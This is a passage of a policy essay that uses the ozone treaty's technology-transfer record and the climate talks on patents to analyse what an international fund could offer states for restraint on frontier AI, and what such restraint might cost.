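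China's $150 million grant for closing CFC factories came without a separate sum for patents, but a country could decide how to use such a grant to meet its targets. *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (Seidel and Ye, 2015) reports that China spent part of the money on developing an HFC-134a plant. The flexibility therefore helped a country that could develop the technology at home, but it would have been less useful to one that had to buy a licence from an unwilling owner.

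### How often patents got in the way

Seidel and Ye, of an American research group, found that the Multilateral Fund had explicitly paid for patents or licences in only a small number of more than a thousand investment projects. They also cite a 2007 review that identified two cases in which patents had held a project back, both in India. One involved HFC-134a, and in the other a company had trouble getting a licence to distribute a halon substitute.

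Most projects converted factories that used CFCs, and these factories could buy what they needed. When Thai refrigerator makers switched in the early 1990s, most of the money went on test chambers, technical help, and equipment for blowing foam and filling refrigerators with refrigerant. Only two cases involved an explicit fee for technology. In the others, the companies' Japanese or American partners either charged nothing beyond their existing agreements or included the fee in the price of their help.

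The ten-year delay for developing countries also helped. Many patents on making HFC-134a dated from the 1980s and early 1990s, so they would have expired before these countries had to make large cuts. In the Philippines, the fund agreed to pay a tobacco company's royalties of 9 to 12 cents a pound on a process that replaced CFC-11, but the patent had expired by the time the project started, so nobody paid the royalty. In many smaller countries, companies had never filed patents.

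Paying for a licence did not guarantee that the technology would work. The fund allowed $50,000 per machine for a patented way of making foam with liquid carbon dioxide. Many of the factories using it had technical problems and went back to methylene chloride, a toxic alternative. The Executive Committee stopped approving such projects.

Seidel and Ye's method would miss some of the damage patents did, so patents may have been a bigger obstacle than these findings suggest. They relied mainly on guidelines and on interviews with staff at the fund and its agencies. If Khosla is right, companies without a licence never submitted a project, so they would not appear in the fund's files. The price of a patent can also be hidden in the price of a machine or a chemical. The evidence is good that patents rarely stopped factories from giving up CFCs, but much weaker on whether patents kept developing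 countries from making the substitutes.

Access to technology became an issue again when governments negotiated limits on HFCs. By September 2015, companies had filed more than 800 patents and applications relating to HFO-1234yf, a car coolant that warms the climate far less than HFC-134a. Honeywell and Arkema accounted for over 300 of them. Honeywell also claimed patent rights over the use of the coolant in car air conditioning, so a rival that invented its own way of making HFO-1234yf might still have needed Honeywell's permission to sell it for cars. In 2016, Down To Earth warned that car air conditioning would be at the mercy of three companies.

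Seidel and Ye were less worried, partly because Chinese companies and universities had already filed patents on their own production processes. They suggested that the Multilateral Fund could arrange a patent pool, negotiating one fee for a technology and using the licence in many projects. This would strengthen the buyers' bargaining position, but the owner would still have to agree. Some owners charge nothing: in 2015 the Japanese company Daikin offered every manufacturer free use of 93 patents on air conditioning with HFC-32, which could also help make its preferred refrigerant the standard.

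### Patents in the climate talks

In the climate negotiations before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, developing countries made proposals including patent pools, a fund to buy licences, and compulsory licensing, in which a government lets others use a patent without the owner's consent in return for a fee. Rich countries opposed these ideas, arguing that weaker patents would discourage companies from inventing clean technology.

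The agreement governments reached in Cancún a year later did not mention patents. It created a Technology Mechanism, with a committee for policy and a Climate Technology Centre and Network to carry out the work. The centre gives developing countries advice and technical help on request, but it has no power over patents. The climate convention's budget does not cover the centre, so its host organisation must raise the money, as UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* explains.

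Governments had the same argument in Belém in November 2025, over a new programme to help countries carry out their technology plans. Kung (2025), in *Consensus reached on TIP modalities but ambition falls short*, reports that the main group of developing countries, with strong support from India, China and the Arab states, wanted the programme to deal with trade barriers and intellectual property. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan opposed this. Britain said the subject went beyond the programme's mandate, and the EU said the Technology Mechanism was the wrong place for it.

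The parties deleted all three draft paragraphs that mentioned intellectual property, including the mildest, which would only have had countries exchange information about intellectual property barriers. The Third World Network, which published Kung's account, is not neutral, but the adopted text supports the account, since it refers to "challenges" and "lessons learned" without mentioning patents.

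Developing countries got a longer programme, which will run until at least 2034. Japan, Britain and the EU had wanted to reconsider it after about two years. Its funding is less certain. The final text only invites the convention's funds to support the programme "within their mandates", whereas an earlier draft would have asked them to include it in their replenishments.

The four technology items at the Antalya conference of November 2026, listed in UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026), covered reports, reviews and the choice of a host for the Climate Technology Centre. The conference did not reopen the argument about patents. Chatterjee and Kung count seven technology decisions and call the one on the host the most significant. The draft negotiators prepared in June, UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* (2026), would have kept UNEP as host for five more years, with two possible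 renewals. Negotiators had not settled the paragraph on funding. One version invited developed countries to provide "adequate, predictable and sustained" money, and the other listed a wide range of possible sources.

After more than 15 years, developing countries have an advice centre and a series of dialogues, the first due in June 2027, but no right to any technology. They have still been able to buy solar panels and batteries, mostly from China, just as refrigerator factories could buy new machines under the ozone treaty.

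### What an AI fund could hand over

A government that joins an AI agreement might want a subscription to a finished model, the means to build its own, or something in between. The table compares the main possibilities. Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, copy it, and remove its safeguards.

| Transfer | What the recipient can do | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Help towards becoming a rival |
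|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Use a model on the supplier's servers | Yes, at once | Small, though a developer can train a competing model on the answers |
| Hosted compute | Run and train models in the supplier's data centre | Yes, at once | Moderate, if the supplier limits the size of jobs |
| Chips | Run and train models at home | No, but they become outdated | Large, if there are enough of them |
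| Trained people | Build and adapt models with the chips available | No | Slow but lasting |
| Weights of a frontier model | Run and modify the model without training it | No | Large and immediate |

A company that learned to make HFC-134a could take customers from DuPont, but this did not make its country a military rival of the United States. Frontier AI could help a state break into computer networks, design weapons or speed up its own research. The items in the table that would best compensate a state for stopping frontier development are also the ones that would help it most if it broke the agreement.

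American export policy shows how much access to AI technology matters to governments. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries outside a group of close allies. It would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable models whose developers keep them private. Many of the countries facing the caps were not rivals of the United States, but officials feared that chips or weights would pass through them to China. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

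A month earlier, however, the Trump administration had restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier export limits. Nvidia wanted to sell it and expected the decision to cost up to $5.5 billion. Here a government blocked the sale, whereas in the HFC-134a dispute governments had promised the technology but a company would not provide it on terms that India could accept.

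The administration considered more than security. That summer it agreed to let H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, and in January 2026 it began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. China questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged its companies from buying the chip. American policy on the H20 had reversed within months, so a country that gave up its own AI programme in exchange for ten years of chip deliveries would be taking a considerable risk.

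The ozone treaty offers one small precedent for working around a hostile government. Cuba needed to replace the CFCs in its medical inhalers, but American restrictions made it hard to get help from US companies and experts, and the first licences it looked into cost too much. The Multilateral Fund set aside $1 million for a technology transfer fee and spent it on other experts, who worked with Cuban industry to convert the inhalers. An AI fund could similarly pay for training and advisers when it could not deliver hardware, although governments can restrict that help too, as the United States has done since 2022 by requiring Americans to have a licence to help make advanced chips in China.

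An AI agreement that copied Article 10A would therefore keep its main weakness, the need for the technology owners' consent, and would also need the consent of their governments. Governments could commit in advance to license any delivery the fund had approved, and the fund could sign fixed-price supply contracts before a recipient gave anything up. For a country far from the frontier, model access and hosted compute would cover most practical needs, and companies already want to sell them.

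A state that could soon build frontier models would find such promises much harder to get. It might insist on large numbers of chips or the weights of a leading model, and the United States would be unlikely to give either to China. Older weights are a poor substitute, since several developers already let anyone download theirs.

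## How much it would cost to pay for restraint on frontier AI

A state that could soon build frontier AI might accept money for restraint if nobody would give it chips or model weights. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much it would need. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* outlines one way to produce an estimate, which is to treat the most important states as rational actors, put numbers on each one's beliefs about AI's risks and benefits and its chance of building frontier AI first, and calculate what it would gain or lose. The paper itself discusses these factors only qualitatively.

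Other researchers have priced parts of the problem, such as monitoring equipment and delays to data centres. Together with company accounts from late 2026, their figures allow a rough calculation in three layers:

price = administrative cost + expected profit given up + premium for security and status

A state that gained something by joining, such as a lower risk of disaster, would accept a smaller payment. Many of the inputs are invented round numbers, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the cost.

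### States with no frontier programme

For most governments, only the first layer matters. The invented country that needed 20 extra officers and a chip register would spend $400,000 to set up the register and then $1 million a year. If 150 countries had the same costs, a fund would need $60 million at the start and $150 million a year. The annual amount is close to the $120 million a year in new contributions that donors agreed to give the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029.

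These countries might also lose the better models that unrestricted development would have produced. But if the frontier states stopped, a country would lose those models whether or not it joined, so joining would not cause the loss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also preserve a country's access to current AI applications.

A country could ask for more if developers might move there to escape the limits. MIRI, the research institute that proposed that agreement, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter development in countries outside it. If so, a country without chips could not ask for much in return for restraint. A flat payment of $20 million a year to each of the 150 countries would cost twenty times as much as covering their administrative costs.

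### A state with a chance of building a lab

Suppose a national lab would earn $10 billion a year for ten years, after running costs. At a discount rate of 5%, those profits are worth about $77 billion today:

$10 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.05 = $77.2 billion

If the lab has only a 20% chance of success, the state gives up an expected $15 billion by cancelling it. The table shows the expected loss, in billions of dollars, for different chances of success and years of profit.

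| Chance of success | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 8.7 | 15.4 | 24.9 | 40 |
| 50% | 21.6 | 38.6 | 62.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 43.3 | 77.2 | 124.6 | 200 |

A temporary limit would cost much less than a ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a five-year term that the parties could extend by two years. If the lab could open five years late with the same prospects, its ten years of profit would be worth $60.5 billion today. The delay would therefore cost $16.7 billion if success were certain, and $3.3 billion if the chance of success were 20%.

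By not trying, the state would also save the cost of the attempt, which has risen steeply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives training costs of $2.1 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also quotes a 2024 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that frontier models would soon cost about $1 billion and the next generation perhaps $10 billion. If the state has to spend $10 billion for its 20% chance, it gives up only $5.4 billion by not trying. If it has to spend $20 billion, it can expect to lose $4.6 billion by trying, and a fund would owe it nothing for lost profit. Once it has spent the money, however, it would give up the full $15.4 billion by stopping, which is another reason to pay a state before it builds.

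A government might go ahead with the $20 billion lab anyway. If it understood the odds, it must value the security and status of having its own lab at $4.6 billion or more. This gives a rough lower limit on the third layer, though outsiders couldn't tell whether the government valued the lab that highly or was too optimistic about the odds.

Access to other countries' AI lowers the price further. Suppose local companies could earn $4 billion a year by building products on rented foreign models, but not if the national lab succeeded. Cancelling the lab then costs the state $6 billion a year in the one case in five where it would have worked, so the price falls from $15.4 billion to $9.3 billion. If only members of the agreement could rent the models, joining would bring in a certain $4 billion a year, compared with an average of $2 billion from the lab. The state would then need no payment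 for lost profit, provided it trusted its suppliers not to cut it off.

The agreement itself could also raise the price, because a lab that carries on when others stop has fewer competitors. If that raised the chance of success for the state in our example to 40% and its profits to $30 billion a year, it could demand $93 billion to join. But if members refused to sell it chips and its chance fell to 2%, the prospect of the same profits would be worth less than $5 billion. Export controls could therefore save a fund far more than hard bargaining over the state's costs.

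It is uncertain how many states are in this position. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build frontier models within a few years by pooling their computing power, though they would probably need to invest much more to keep up. If a fund assessed five countries' claims separately, and each had a 20% chance of earning $10 billion a year, it would pay each country $2 billion a year, or $10 billion in total. But if the five could succeed only by working together on one lab, with a 50% chance of earning that $10 billion, their combined expected profit would be $5 billion a year, and the fund would be paying twice as much as it needed to.

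### A state already at the frontier

An estimate for the United States can start from the revenue of actual companies. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to its stock-market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's sales were running at $50 billion a year in early October, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). They had not grown by the end of November, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

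At these rates, the two companies together take in about $118 billion a year, but little of that is profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, its operating margin was 15%. If both companies earned that margin, they would make $17.7 billion a year, which over ten years would be worth $137 billion today. If their sales grew fivefold at the same margin, the figure would be $683 billion. Both sums leave out Google and other American developers, and neither deducts stock-based pay, which is a cost to shareholders.

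A limit on new models would not necessarily end these sales. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, such as 70%, to serve outside customers. In a complete pause, the share would be 100%. Companies would keep their customers and stop paying for new training runs, so profits might rise at first. Then competition would probably push prices down as rivals' models became equally good. New models and discounts had already cut Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

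Companies have also promised to buy equipment and computing power. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion is conditional or can be terminated, and some payments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). If a treaty left Anthropic with data centres it could not use, it might still owe much of the remaining $682 billion. But payments to American suppliers would stay within the country, so the national loss would be the value of the idle equipment. That loss would be small if Anthropic could use most of the equipment to serve customers.

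Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that spending on data centres, their power supplies and their chips will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. If governments stopped this spending tomorrow, the remaining money would be available for other uses. A short delay would cost less than stopping altogether. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, or more than 5% of its lifetime value. At that rate, delaying ten gigawatts of new data centres by a year would cost at least $50 billion.

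The AI boom has raised American GDP by less than the extra spending on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without that spending. The model estimated that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Data centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. A treaty that halted the boom would therefore also cost countries that export chips and servers, and they might ask for compensation too.

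Furman puts current investment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That implies a GDP of roughly $34 trillion, and on that basis the boom adds $100 billion to $200 billion a year. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. Interest rates would probably also fall, helping other industries such as housing, so it would be wrong to count $200 billion as lost every year.

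These figures leave out any gain in productivity, which Furman calls "debatable and not large" so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find small effects on productivity and jobs. But a government deciding whether to accept limits would care mostly about future gains. Suppose unrestricted AI would add one percentage point a year to growth for ten years, in an economy that would otherwise stay at $34 trillion. The output lost over that decade would be worth nearly $14 trillion today, about a hundred times the $137 billion in profits. The second layer is extremely uncertain because nobody can yet show whether the extra growth would be one point, five points or nothing.

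The first layer would cost far less. Rodriguez and Cox discuss Plan A, a proposal for countries with major AI programmes to regulate their own companies and check on one another. They put the cost of the initial monitoring hardware at under $10 billion, which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. On $840 billion of investment a year, that increase would come to $0.8 billion to $8 billion.

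The third layer may have no finite price, because a state that gives up power may then be unable to make others keep paying. The US government allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, but we can infer little from that about what it would want in return for stopping its best AI laboratories.

### Why market value is a poor guide

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its closing price on the first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. That valuation may not be a good measure of what the United States would lose by shutting the company down.

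However, part of the loss would fall on foreign shareholders, and Americans who own no shares would lose a useful product. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, argues that critics overlook how much ordinary people gain from new technology, and cites research that found online shopping brought consumers large benefits. A company's value includes only the part of those benefits that it can turn into profit. It also includes profits taken from other companies, which are not a gain to the United States if those companies are American.

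Market value also leaves out harm to people who are neither shareholders nor customers. Suppose a treaty cut a company's value by $800 billion and foreigners owned a quarter of the shares. Americans would lose $600 billion as shareholders and, say, another $300 billion as users. If the treaty also spared them cyberattacks, accidents and other damage with an expected cost of $1 trillion, the country would gain $100 billion. With $500 billion of avoided damage, it would lose $400 billion, even though the share price would be the same in both cases.

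### What payers would gain

Payers would not offer more than restraint is worth to them. If their main aim is to avoid a catastrophe, the limit could be very high. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American agencies typically value a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

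How much a country should spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones multiplies three factors to get the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The effectiveness of 0.01 means that raising spending by 1% would cut the risk by 0.01% of its level. The 180 is the value of a life divided by a year's consumption per person. Jones counts only people alive today. In the full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, except mainly where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The average justified spending across many simulations is above 8% of GDP.

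*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even higher figure. It calculates that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk completely, even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts.

At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans would be worth $3,400 trillion. The United States would therefore gain by paying the full $15.4 billion for restraint by the state with a 20% chance if that restraint cut each American's risk of death by more than about 1 in 220,000.

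By the same method, the United States might not need to be paid at all. The $14 trillion in lost growth is about 0.4% of $3,400 trillion, so if stopping would cut each American's risk of death by more than 0.4 percentage points, the country would be better off stopping even without payment. But stopping alone might not cut the risk that much if other countries kept developing AI. AI could also save lives by speeding up medical research, and Jones notes that earlier work found fairly large risks worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

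Both studies describe what a country should be willing to pay, which may be far from what its government will pay. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks about safety spending in general, not compensation for stopping. Paying one state also achieves little if another takes its place, so the effectiveness factor could be close to zero until most capable states have joined. Each payer would prefer the others to pay, and governments may not accept the risk estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

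The table compares yearly sums, using the invented examples for the AI payments.

| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| New money for the ozone fund, 2027–2029 | 0.12 |
| Pledges to the GEF, 2026–2030 | About 1.1 |
| Administrative costs of 150 states with no frontier programme | 0.15 |
| Expected profits of five states, each with a 20% chance | 10 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits at a 15% margin | 17.7 |
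| 1% of American GDP | 340 |

A fund the size of the GEF could cover the administrative costs several times over, but only about a tenth of the payments to the five states. Those payments would still be less than 0.03% of American GDP, so donors could find the money if they took the danger seriously. Their reluctance to give the ozone fund even a third of its estimated needs in new money suggests that they would first have to be persuaded the danger is serious.

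The United States and China could offer each other restraint instead of cash. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, so the United States could pause for only about that long before losing its lead. If China also stopped, the two countries could gain years, and possibly decades, to make AI safer.
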